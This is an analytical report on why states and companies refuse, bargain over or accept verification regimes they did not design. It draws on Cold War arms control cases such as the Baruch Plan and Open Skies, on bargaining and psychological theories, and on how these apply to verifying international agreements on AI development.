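# How states and AI developers respond to verification regimes designed without their participation

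## Verification regimes and what it means to be left out of their design

A verification regime is the set of rules, inspections, data and equipment that one party uses to check whether another is keeping an obligation. The best-known regimes belong to arms control treaties, but others cover nuclear fuel, company accounts, airline emissions and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence. In many of them, the state, company or body that writes the regime (the designer) expects others that had no part in writing it (excluded parties) to submit to its checks. Some excluded parties refuse outright, some bargain and some comply, and their public reasons do not always explain the choice.

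The usual definition of verification comes from a United Nations panel of government experts, whose report appears in *Verification in all its aspects* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2008). The panel described verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations, which may come from a treaty or from a decision of a body such as the UN Security Council. A state can therefore be subject to verification on terms it neither wrote nor chose, as Iraq was when the Council ordered it to disarm in 1991.

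Monitoring is the collection of data, which is narrower than verification. Enforcement comes later and is the response to a breach. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, separates the three. *Putting the CTBT into Practice*, from the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, describes a network of over 300 stations that record sound waves in the earth, oceans and atmosphere and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. An international data centre picks out events from the background noise and sends bulletins to member states. It does so within hours of a suspected test, according to *International Data Centre*, a page from the CTBTO, the body preparing the treaty's operation. Governments themselves decide whether a state broke its promise, after analysing the events that worry them and, if they choose, asking for an inspection of the site.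 Sanctions would be a further step.

Writers on AI mostly separate verification from enforcement too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists enforcement as a separate component of an agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat verification as the detection of non-compliance, after which someone still has to penalise or stop the offender. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agency refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the Security Council. Baker and colleagues also describe AI chips locked so that they cannot run a forbidden workload. Such a chip would both verify and enforce, and a party excluded from the regime's design has more to fear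 from it than from a device that only measures, because the penalty would take effect without any diplomatic step. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action by this kind of equipment.

### The parts of a regime

The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. For a party that did not write the rules, it helps to split these parts further and ask who controls each one.

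The wording of an obligation determines what anyone can check. A total ban is easier to verify than a limit, because a single forbidden item proves a violation. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that this encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to ban all intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987 instead of allowing a few. Evidence may come from a party's own declarations, satellite images, sensor readings or on-site inspections by foreign or international inspectors. How much evidence is enough is a political choice. The American negotiator Paul Nitze asked only that his side be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, and Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) applies this standard to AI in weapons.

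The evidence may be collected by a rival's intelligence services, an international agency or, in AI, an outside evaluator, meaning a person or body not employed by an AI developer that tests its models or inspects its practices. According to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the host of an inspection certifies the measuring device, which means making sure that it is safe and gives away no secrets. The monitoring party authenticates the device, which means making sure that its readings are genuine. Either side can veto the design, and the monitor may not supply a "black box" whose workings the host cannot examine. A regime designed without the host gives it no such veto unless the designer chooses to grant one.

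A verification regime also needs someone to judge compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that the treaties between Washington and Moscow created no independent body to settle disputes. Each side analysed the data and decided for itself whether the other was complying, and the two could argue their disagreements in a joint commission. The UN panel took a similar view of multilateral treaties, saying that an international body may do the checking but the member states make the final assessment. Responses to a breach range from a private request for an explanation to withdrawal from the treaty, sanctions or, in commercial regimes, loss of access to a market.

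### Degrees of participation

Exclusion is a matter of degree. A party is fully excluded if the designer presents it with a finished text. It is consulted if it can comment on a draft, though the designer can ignore its comments. It can amend the regime if it has a vote or a veto over changes, even if others fixed the original text before it joined. It is a co-author if it negotiates the text from the start, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missile treaties.

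Consultation can matter even when it gives those consulted no power. UNIDIR calls it vital in its handbook to involve industry early in negotiations, and gives the example of chemical companies. They feared that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 would expose trade secrets and disrupt production, but by 2003 this had not happened. UNIDIR recommends trial inspections to allay such fears beforehand.

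Excluded parties may have fewer rights under international norms than it seems. In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission, to which every UN member belongs, agreed on sixteen Principles of Verification. The tenth gives all states equal rights to take part in verifying agreements "to which they are parties". This covers carrying out checks but not drafting the rules for them, and it does not extend to non-parties, even those the designers want to bind. In other cases, the state under scrutiny designs the regime and its audience is left out. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, propose "demonstrative verification", in which a state sets up measures to prove its own compliance to an international audience. Because that audience has no part in the design, they require a detailed protocol and open data, and suggest independent observers.

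A party excluded from drafting a regime may still negotiate how it is applied, though this does not change the underlying obligation. UNIDIR notes that negotiators who run short of time often leave details until implementation, and those details can decide whether a government finds a regime tolerable. The main instrument is managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The host may cover equipment, switch off certain computers, or open only some areas of a site, perhaps selected at random. Some treaties also let a state reject individual inspectors or all inspectors of a given nationality.

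A government and its country's companies can also differ in how much they participate in a regime's design. A designer may consult a foreign company but ignore its government, or negotiate with the government without involving the company, and the two may then respond differently to the regime.

### How excluded parties respond

Seven responses recur in the historical and current cases.

| Response | What the excluded party does | Illustration |
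|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Stays outside the regime or keeps inspectors out | The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy |
| Compliance | Accepts the checks as written | Most foreign airlines sent the European Union the emissions data it demanded for 2011 |
| Compliance under protest | Obeys while disputing the designer's right to ask | American airlines said that they would obey the same scheme under protest |
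| Bargaining for changes | Makes acceptance depend on different terms | West Germany pressed for limits on where nuclear inspectors could go |
| Counter-regime | Sets up a rival set of checks or a rival forum | Brazil and Argentina created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants |
| Leaving the market | Gives up the business that brings the checks with it | Chinese state-owned companies took their shares off the New York Stock Exchange during a dispute over audit inspections |
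| Retaliation | Imposes a cost on the designer in some other field | China held up orders for Airbus aircraft during the dispute over airline emissions |

A party can combine these responses or move from one to another. Refusal is often an opening position in a bargain, and complying under protest preserves a legal or diplomatic claim for later use.

### What they object to

The broadest objection is that no foreign authority may inspect a state's territory, or regulate what happens there, without that state's agreement. This sovereignty objection often appears with the unilateralism objection, which is that one party has no right to decide alone how others are checked. A sovereignty objection can apply to any inspector, whereas a unilateralism objection should weaken once the objector helps write the rules. The unilateralism objection denies the regime procedural legitimacy, the acceptance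 that rests on how a rule was made, whatever it says or achieves. The thirteenth of the UN principles supports both objections, since it describes verification as work done by the parties, or by an organisation acting with their "explicit consent". That is hard to reconcile with the Security Council's power to impose inspections, and UNIDIR concedes that some of the principles contradict each other.

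Another complaint concerns unequal obligations. Arms control is usually reciprocal, so the designer accepts the same checks it asks of others. According to UNIDIR, each party wants to look as deeply as possible into the others' affairs and can expect to do so only if it accepts equal intrusion. But drafters decide which states must accept checks, and a regime can treat those states equally while exempting others. The handbook cites nuclear safeguards as an example of equal treatment because the IAEA checks every non-nuclear member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whether or not anyone suspects it. India, also accurately, called the same treaty discriminatory because the five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty.

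States have reason to fear espionage through inspections. Inspectors who visit a base to count one type of missile will see other things on the way, and a state may request an inspection as a cover for gathering information unrelated to the treaty. UNIDIR found in 2003 that challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's demand, had been rare and that treaty parties had not abused them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the information needed to verify a treaty is usually narrower than what an intelligence service would like to have. A regime can in principle collect only what verification requires. This is harder with AI, because the valuable secrets (a model's weights, training data and algorithms) are close to what an inspector would need to examine. Mittelsteadt regards secrecy as one of the main obstacles to inspecting AI systems.

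Even parties that accept inspection in principle worry about who controls the data and equipment. Allan Krass, in SIPRI's *Verification* (1985), observed that many states found it highly unsatisfactory for the few owners of advanced satellites to do all the monitoring, and would have preferred an international system. UNIDIR suggests restricting a regime to commercially available technology, or sharing whatever technology it uses with all members. Rich states have the same worry when they host inspections. *Technical Equipment Inspection (TEI) Program* (1997) describes how the United States examined foreign inspection teams' instruments for risks to its national security. In AI, the objection arises over location verification, a technical check that an exported AI chip is where its buyer said it would be. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chipmaker Nvidia about possible tracking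 functions in its products.

The remaining objection is that checks preserve the designer's lead. If a regime caps an activity at a level the designer has already passed, the latecomer bears most of the burden. Under the fifteenth UN principle, verification should not jeopardise a state's "economic, technological and social development", and Baker and colleagues accept that badly restrained AI verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. The objection is often to the obligation more than to the checks, so better inspection procedures do little to answer it.

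### Telling a reason from a pretext

UNIDIR remarks that an effective regime may put off a small number of states, either because they do not intend to keep their promises or because they fear its intrusiveness. Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart, because a government that wants to keep a weapon or protect an industry has good reason to cite sovereignty instead, which wins allies that its real motive would not.

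Designers have mixed motives too. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but later admitted the violation. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and that the radar's military importance was questionable. They also point out that the United States made the charge public shortly after announcing its own missile defence programme, which was incompatible with the treaty, and that the charge helped the administration answer the programme's opponents.

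One way to tell whether an objection is a reason or a pretext is to see whether the party still objects after the designer removes the feature it complained about. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to identify the type inside, but the parties set the machine's resolution too low to reveal the design. A host that had objected only to losing design secrets would have had no grounds left. If it had then kept raising new objections, the espionage complaint would have looked like a pretext. This test can mislead when a party sincerely holds several objections, because meeting one leaves the others unresolved. It can also mislead when the host has no good reason to believe the feature is gone. For example, a promise that a device does not transmit data does not resolve the objection if the host cannot open the device.

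The other test is whether the objector accepts similar checks from others. What this shows depends on the complaint. A state that calls all foreign inspection a breach of sovereignty, and then admits another country's inspectors to the same plants, evidently objects to something else. If it complained only that a rival had written the rules alone, the same behaviour suggests that the complaint is sincere. A state that turns away every inspector, including those from bodies it helped to found, probably does not want to be inspected at all. Differences in trust make the result harder to interpret, since a state may reasonably show an ally what it would hide from an enemy.

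### Choice of cases

The cases in the following sections are not a random sample. This report includes cases from arms control, nuclear safeguards, financial audits and airline emissions because those disputes ran long enough for their outcomes to be clear. The AI cases date from 2025 and 2026. Most are unfinished, and in several nobody has yet offered the concession that would test the objection. American or European designers wrote most of the regimes. Open disputes are also over-represented, because there is little record of states quietly accepting a foreign rule and even less of designers dropping a plan after private consultations. The number of refusals among these cases therefore does not show how often excluded parties refuse in general. Podvig and Woolf's study has a similar limit. Its three disputes are illustrative and exclude those in which Moscow was the accuser, though Podvig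 and Woolf expect their general conclusions to hold there as well.

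## Why a party might refuse checks it did not design

An excluded party's reason for refusing determines which concession would satisfy it. Inspection may expose secrets that an enemy could use, or the party may think it can do without the regime. It may also distrust the text because a rival wrote it, or resent that nobody asked its opinion. Political scientists and psychologists have mostly studied these reasons separately, using very different kinds of evidence, but a party may have more than one reason for the same refusal.

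### Security cost

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because the inspections needed to prove compliance can also expose a state to attack. Two rivals could save the cost of arming by agreeing in advance to whatever settlement their arms would have won them. Each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect, but inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

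Their model has a monitoring state and a host, which bargain in every period over the same disputed goods. The host may try to arm in secret. If the monitor offers the host everything that a deal saves, the host will keep to the deal as long as

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

δ is the present value of one unit received next period, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the value that a deal saves by avoiding conflict. W is the host's expected payoff once armed, and V is its payoff if punished. The left side is the host's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

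To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose the disputed goods are worth 1 unit per period and 10 units in all, which makes δ 0.9. A war or an arms race would leave the monitor with 6 units and the host with 2, and destroy the other 2, so S is 2. A newly armed host could expect 7 units. An attempt to arm costs 0.1 units and succeeds one time in five.

If the monitor relies on satellites that catch a fifth of attempts, a host that cheats has a 36% chance of losing its reward. There is a 20% chance that it succeeds in arming, which everyone would notice, and a 16% chance that it fails and the satellites catch it. Its expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × 0.36 × 2, or 0.65, and its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 2) − 0.1, or 0.80. Because the gain is larger, the host would cheat. The monitor knows this, so there is no deal. The satellites would have to catch about 31% of attempts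 to make a deal possible.

If the host admits inspectors who catch 60% of attempts, its expected loss from cheating rises to 1.22. The inspectors also learn things that improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict from 6 to 6.5 and cut the host's from 2 to 1.5. Because the host is weaker, its expected gain from secret arming rises slightly, to 0.89, but this is still less than the expected loss.

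The host must also consider whether the monitor would attack. After the current period, 9 units remain to divide. The monitor could get 5.85 by attacking in the next period (0.9 × 6.5), and the host could get 2.6 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. These add up to 8.45, so some division of the 9 units leaves both sides better off than breaking the deal. If the inspections had raised the monitor's prospects to 7.5 instead of 6.5, and cut the host's to 0.5, the monitor could get 6.75 and the host still 2.6. These add up to 9.35, so no division of the 9 units would satisfy both sides. The host would turn the inspectors away, even though they would have caught enough cheating to deter it. With these numbers, a deal becomes impossible once inspection raises the monitor's prospects above about 7.1.

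If inspection revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could open itself up until detection was likely enough to deter cheating. The model also has only the monitor make offers, which the host can accept or reject. Coe and Vaynman say that this simplification is harmless, because their results depend on whether a deal saves anything and not on how the two sides share the saving. On this account, an excluded party may get worse terms but has no reason to refuse a regime merely because a rival wrote it.

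Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government had suspended the weapons programmes that UN inspectors were looking for, yet it went on obstructing them. Coe and Vaynman use work by Gregory Koblentz to show that almost all the obstruction took place at presidential palaces and sites belonging to the Special Security Office. This office had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

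Between the world wars, Britain refused inspection of its own forces to hide their shortages, even though it had helped impose intrusive supervision on defeated Germany and thought that the supervision worked. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had dwindled, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections.

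This evidence is largely officials' statements about their own fears, and some of those statements may have been pretexts. The model also assumes that both sides know everything except whether the host is arming. Coe and Vaynman themselves say that the Americans were largely unaware of how dangerous the inspections in Iraq were to Saddam, so misunderstanding may have contributed to the failure, though the model predicts failure even without it.

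The model does not include losses to the civilian economy. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked the ban without inspectors, but that the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) later took up the problem of how states can restrict a technology's military use without giving up its valuable civilian uses.

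States may instead refuse checks because the terms favour the designer. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and first Bush administrations spoke of strategic stability while seeking limits that reduced Soviet advantages in numbers and left American high technology unconstrained. Responding to earlier work of this kind, Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that believes in superiority should want to achieve it as cheaply as possible. This explains why the stronger state would want a treaty, but not why the weaker one would sign it. The timing of agreements may also depend on domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible.

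### Bargaining power

In Coe and Vaynman's model, no regime can exist unless the host agrees to it. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, examines regimes that can start without some of the states they affect. He argues that the states that benefit from such a regime have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still benefit even if the states that lose from it stayed out. The losers cannot stop the regime by refusing to join, and once the others go ahead, the losers can no longer keep the status quo they would have preferred.

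Suppose a government values the old arrangements at 5, membership of the new regime at 3 and exclusion from it at 1. It would vote against the regime if it had a vote. Once other governments set up the regime, the old arrangements are gone, and the government joins because 3 is better than 1. It is worse off than before, although nobody forced it to sign. Gruber applies this argument to European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. When Mexico asked the United States for a trade agreement in 1990, Canada already had one, so Mexico could not go back to the time when neither country had special access to the American market.

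In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praises Gruber for a new insight into why states join institutions that balance-of-power considerations should lead them to avoid, but disputes his explanation for the growing number and strength of these institutions. Gruber's theory is also difficult to test, because reluctant and willing members sign the same document. Telling them apart requires evidence that the reluctant state preferred the old situation. Its earlier objections are some evidence, but it may have exaggerated them to get better terms.

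Go-it-alone power also requires a regime that works without the excluded party. The European Union can demand emissions data from any airline that lands at its airports, but an American arms treaty with Britain would not have limited Soviet missiles. Like the European Union, a government that controls the supply of advanced AI chips can attach conditions to access, but only until buyers find another supplier.

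### Authorship

Both of these theories suppose that a party judges a regime by its consequences. Psychologists have found that people also judge a proposal by who made it, and tend to think less of an offer because it comes from an adversary. This tendency is called reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea in 1988, and Ross wrote about it in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

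In an early experiment, Stillinger, Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arms. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90% of respondents thought that it favoured the United States or treated the two sides evenly. That share was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The 80% figure is a baseline for separating loyalty to Reagan from distrust of Gorbachev. Compared with that baseline, attributing the plan to Gorbachev lowered the share by 36 percentage points, and attributing it to Reagan raised it by 10.

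*Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies that used real proposals from an active conflict. Israeli Jews rated a plan written by their own government less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Arabs and Jewish hawks considered a proposal attributed to the dovish Israeli government relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The third study explored whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposed them. If they do, precise drafting should weaken the effect, because it leaves less room for an uncharitable reading.

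It can be rational to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. A pedestrian who cannot work out the military effects of an arms cut may sensibly assume that Gorbachev would not propose one that harmed the Soviet Union. On this view, the author's name is evidence about the proposal, and it should matter less to a reader who can analyse the text. The experiments measured opinions of a proposal, which are only one influence on whether a government accepts it, and none of the respondents had to sign anything or live with the result of a refusal.

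### Procedure

The remaining explanation is that people accept rules more readily when they have had a say in making them. Malesky and Taussig's *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* tests this on companies in Vietnam, a one-party state. Earlier work had found some evidence of the effect in individuals. In a laboratory game by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, for example, players complied more with a rule after learning that it came from consultation with their fellow players.

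J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam* describes an experiment on a draft regulation to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. Researchers randomly assigned 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi to three groups. The first group received the draft, with a summary and a video about it, and could comment. Three months later, these firms received a report on how the draft had changed, with replies to some of the comments. The second group received the same initial information but was not invited to comment. The comparison group saw only a video about the efforts of the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a body close to the government, to collect businesses' views. After thirteen months, all the firms received the final regulation, and the chamber offered each a visit from a chemical safety auditor.

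Firms that had the chance to comment were about 9% more likely than the comparison group to let the auditor onto the factory floor. Their average compliance with the relevant clauses was also higher, at 42% against 36%, if every firm that kept the auditor out counts as non-compliant. (J-PAL, which helped to fund the work, gives 40.9% and 35.4%.) Malesky and Taussig report that the result also holds under the weaker assumption that firms refusing the auditor were at most half as likely to comply as those that let the auditor in. Giving firms advance information without inviting them to comment changed neither access nor compliance.

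Only 28% of the invited firms made a comment clear and substantial enough to have affected the regulation. When Malesky and Taussig removed these firms from the analysis, the effect on compliance became larger, so firms getting the clauses they wanted does not explain it. They attribute the effect to greater legitimacy. The share of invited firms that believed regulators knew enough about their industry to regulate it rose by 24 percentage points over the study, compared with 17 points among the other firms.

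That question is about whether regulators are competent, not whether they have a right to make the rules. The visits were also voluntary and came with free advice on how to comply cheaply. A company might welcome such a visitor and still bar an inspector who could fine it. The gains were modest, with average compliance among the invited firms staying below half.

### What would turn a refusal into acceptance

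The explanations disagree about which concessions should work.

| Explanation | What should bring acceptance | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Security cost | Checks that expose fewer secrets, or remote sensing good enough to replace inspectors | A part in the drafting that leaves the checks unchanged |
| Bargaining power | The regime starts anyway, and staying out becomes costly | An invitation to comment |
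| Authorship | The same text from a neutral sponsor, or under joint authorship | Reassurances from the rival that wrote it |
| Procedure | A chance to comment before the text is final | Advance notice of what the text will require |

Coe and Vaynman apply their prediction to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Inspectors at those bases might have gathered targeting information for a later American attack. They conclude that a deal that covered the bases might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. They also suggest using a third-party monitor that would report only whether the host was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the UN inspections in Iraq showed how easily a state can lose that trust.

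Concessions are harder to interpret in practice than in the table because parties tend to make several at once. When two governments draft a text jointly, they change its author, the procedure and usually the checks, so three of the four explanations could account for their signing it. Cases in which only one thing changed are more informative. For instance, if a company accepts an unaltered rule on the day it would otherwise lose a market, bargaining power is the most likely reason.

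The pattern of a refusal is also evidence of its motive. A host worried about secrets should resist at particular places, as Iraq did at the palaces, and cooperate elsewhere, while a government that objects to who wrote the rules should object to all of them. A party that joined because it had no good alternative can be expected to do the minimum and leave when a better option appears, whereas the Vietnamese results suggest that consultation improves day-to-day compliance.

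### How far the experiments carry over

Malesky and Taussig extended a theory about individuals to firms, and applying it to governments stretches it further. A foreign ministry employs people to work out what a proposal would do, so it has less need than a pedestrian to judge the text by its author. But those officials answer to politicians, who may have to defend the agreement to voters or party colleagues who do judge it by its author. Reactive devaluation could then make a rival's draft politically hard to accept, even for a government whose experts consider it harmless. This should matter most where hawks have influence, because the Jewish doves in the Israeli study did not share the hawks' low opinion of the dovish government's proposal.

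The Vietnamese firms were dealing with their own government, whose authority to regulate them was undisputed. A state that rejects a foreign designer's authority may see an invitation to comment as a trap, since a detailed reply could imply that the designer has the right to issue the rules. The state may decline to comment, in which case consultation could not build legitimacy.

Large AI companies also have more access to government than most of the firms in the experiment did. Malesky and Taussig describe Vietnam as a country where big, well-connected firms influence rules informally and small ones rarely get a hearing. Their programme offered a hearing to firms across that whole range, and some of its effect may have come from the novelty. A leading AI developer that already meets ministers at home would probably gain little from a formal invitation to comment. But it may have no contacts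 among a foreign country's regulators, and its position there is closer to that of a small Vietnamese firm.

The security-cost model needs adjusting for companies as well. A company that fears inspection usually worries that a competitor will copy its work. A leak that would ruin the company might not harm its country, so the company could refuse checks that its government would accept. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose little risk to a state when the sites belong to civilian firms with no part in its security. An AI developer that also works for the armed forces is not such a firm, and its government may have its own reasons to keep inspectors out.

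## The Soviet Union and American inspection proposals, 1946 to 1988

For most of the Cold War, the United States proposed inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. Soviet officials said that the proposals preserved an American lead, provided cover for spying or treated the two sides unequally. Between 1986 and 1988, the Soviet Union accepted much of what it had refused, and the United States began to raise its own objections.

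### The Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union helped create the body that considered the first of these proposals. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly set it up the next month and told it to recommend ways to eliminate atomic weapons, with inspections to protect states that complied.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American plan to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose consultants included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspection alone could not stop a government from building bombs, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant with military uses. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission,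 left more of the mining and refining to private industry, added penalties and presented the revised plan on 14 June 1946.

Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch argued that its monopoly on dangerous activities would make inspection easier. Inspectors who found a government running a dangerous plant would not need to determine the plant's purpose to know it was illegal. The authority would also survey the world's uranium and thorium, and its staff would have free passage in and out of every country. It would carry out many inspections in the course of this routine work.

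Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose penalties only if none of its five permanent members objects. Baruch wanted to remove this veto for atomic offences, which ranged from possessing a bomb to obstructing the authority. He argued that there would be no time for long discussion, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

The proposed order of steps favoured the United States. It would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge only once a system of control, with penalties, was working. Until then it would disclose only what the negotiations required and, after ratification, what the authority needed. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources early, while the United States would have given up little and could have abandoned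 the process with little loss.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order of the American plan. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Two committees would meanwhile study the exchange of scientific information and the prevention of harmful uses. Gromyko told reporters that the veto should stay "in any circumstances". Each government had designed a regime in which the other took the first risk, and under the Soviet draft the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them.

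In a telegram to Washington, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador in Moscow called the Soviet draft "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that it obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection" (Smith, 1946). Gromyko's remarks to a committee in July supported this view. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

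The Soviet Union then moved toward accepting inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Joseph Stalin's files. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow about the delegation's "passive defense" and warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. By the end of the year Gromyko accepted that such bodies could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

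His remaining objections, reported in a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), were that the American text did not place the control system firmly under the Security Council, amounted to a revision of the Charter, and did not begin with a ban on the weapons. Gromyko set out the case at greater length on 14 February 1947, in a speech printed in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He called the American proposals "one-sided" and said they came from a wish to keep a monopoly that could not last anyway. The United States was still making bombs while it negotiated, which he described as "a certain kind of lever for political pressure". He agreed that violators should be punished, but said the Council already had the power to punish them under the Charter's rules. He argued that suspending the veto would mean assuming from the start that the great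 powers would be the ones to cheat.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the report containing the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), reporting on the session for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the veto over punishments the only major point of disagreement. This understated the dispute, since Gromyko had repeated his demand for an early ban the same day. The vote also helps to explain why the veto mattered to him. Baruch's rule against the veto would have bound the United States as well, but in a body where the Soviet Union could count on only one ally, majority decisions would usually have favored the United States.

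The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. By early 1947 the plan had no real chance of adoption, according to *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history from OSTI, though token debate continued into 1948.

### Whether other terms would have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes would each have been enough to produce the failure. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe also write that by the middle of 1946 the United States had lost whatever hope it had in international control and, like the Soviet Union, kept negotiating for propaganda.

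Even so, nobody in 1946 offered the changes that would have tested the Soviet objections. Baruch kept the veto clause, although Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Delegates at the June session privately thought the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The United States could have dropped it with little loss, which would have deprived Gromyko of his argument from the Charter. Neither government proposed that year that the two sides move together, for example by having the United States halt production while the authority began its survey.

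The Soviet concession on majority voting gave up little as long as Moscow could still veto any punishment. Moscow had demanded a ban before controls, but in the autumn of 1948 it proposed at the General Assembly that a ban and a convention on control take effect at the same time. It still insisted on a ban, and in a directive that November it told its delegation that a proposed system of production quotas was useless without one. Moscow could have taken this position because it sincerely feared an American monopoly or because it wanted time to finish its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

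The argument that no agreement was possible therefore rests on Stalin's intentions, for which the evidence is good but indirect. Gromyko's recollection came late and included the remark that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Stalin did believe this, a better-worded proposal would have failed unless the United States had also made its promise to disarm believable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that writers on AI governance mostly draw cautionary lessons from the episode.

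### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph those establishments from the air. Both countries would have the same rights and neither would have to disarm, so the proposal avoided the argument over who should go first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower after the session that the idea was an espionage scheme.

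The same rights would have affected the two countries very differently. Soviet planners could already learn a great deal about American bases and factories from published maps, newspapers and commercial aerial photographs. The United States knew little about the Soviet interior, so its pilots would have brought back far more new information, including the location of targets. They might also have found that the Soviet Union had fewer long-range bombers than American officials feared. The security-cost model predicts that a host will refuse to give up this kind of secrecy, even when the other side accepts the same inspections.

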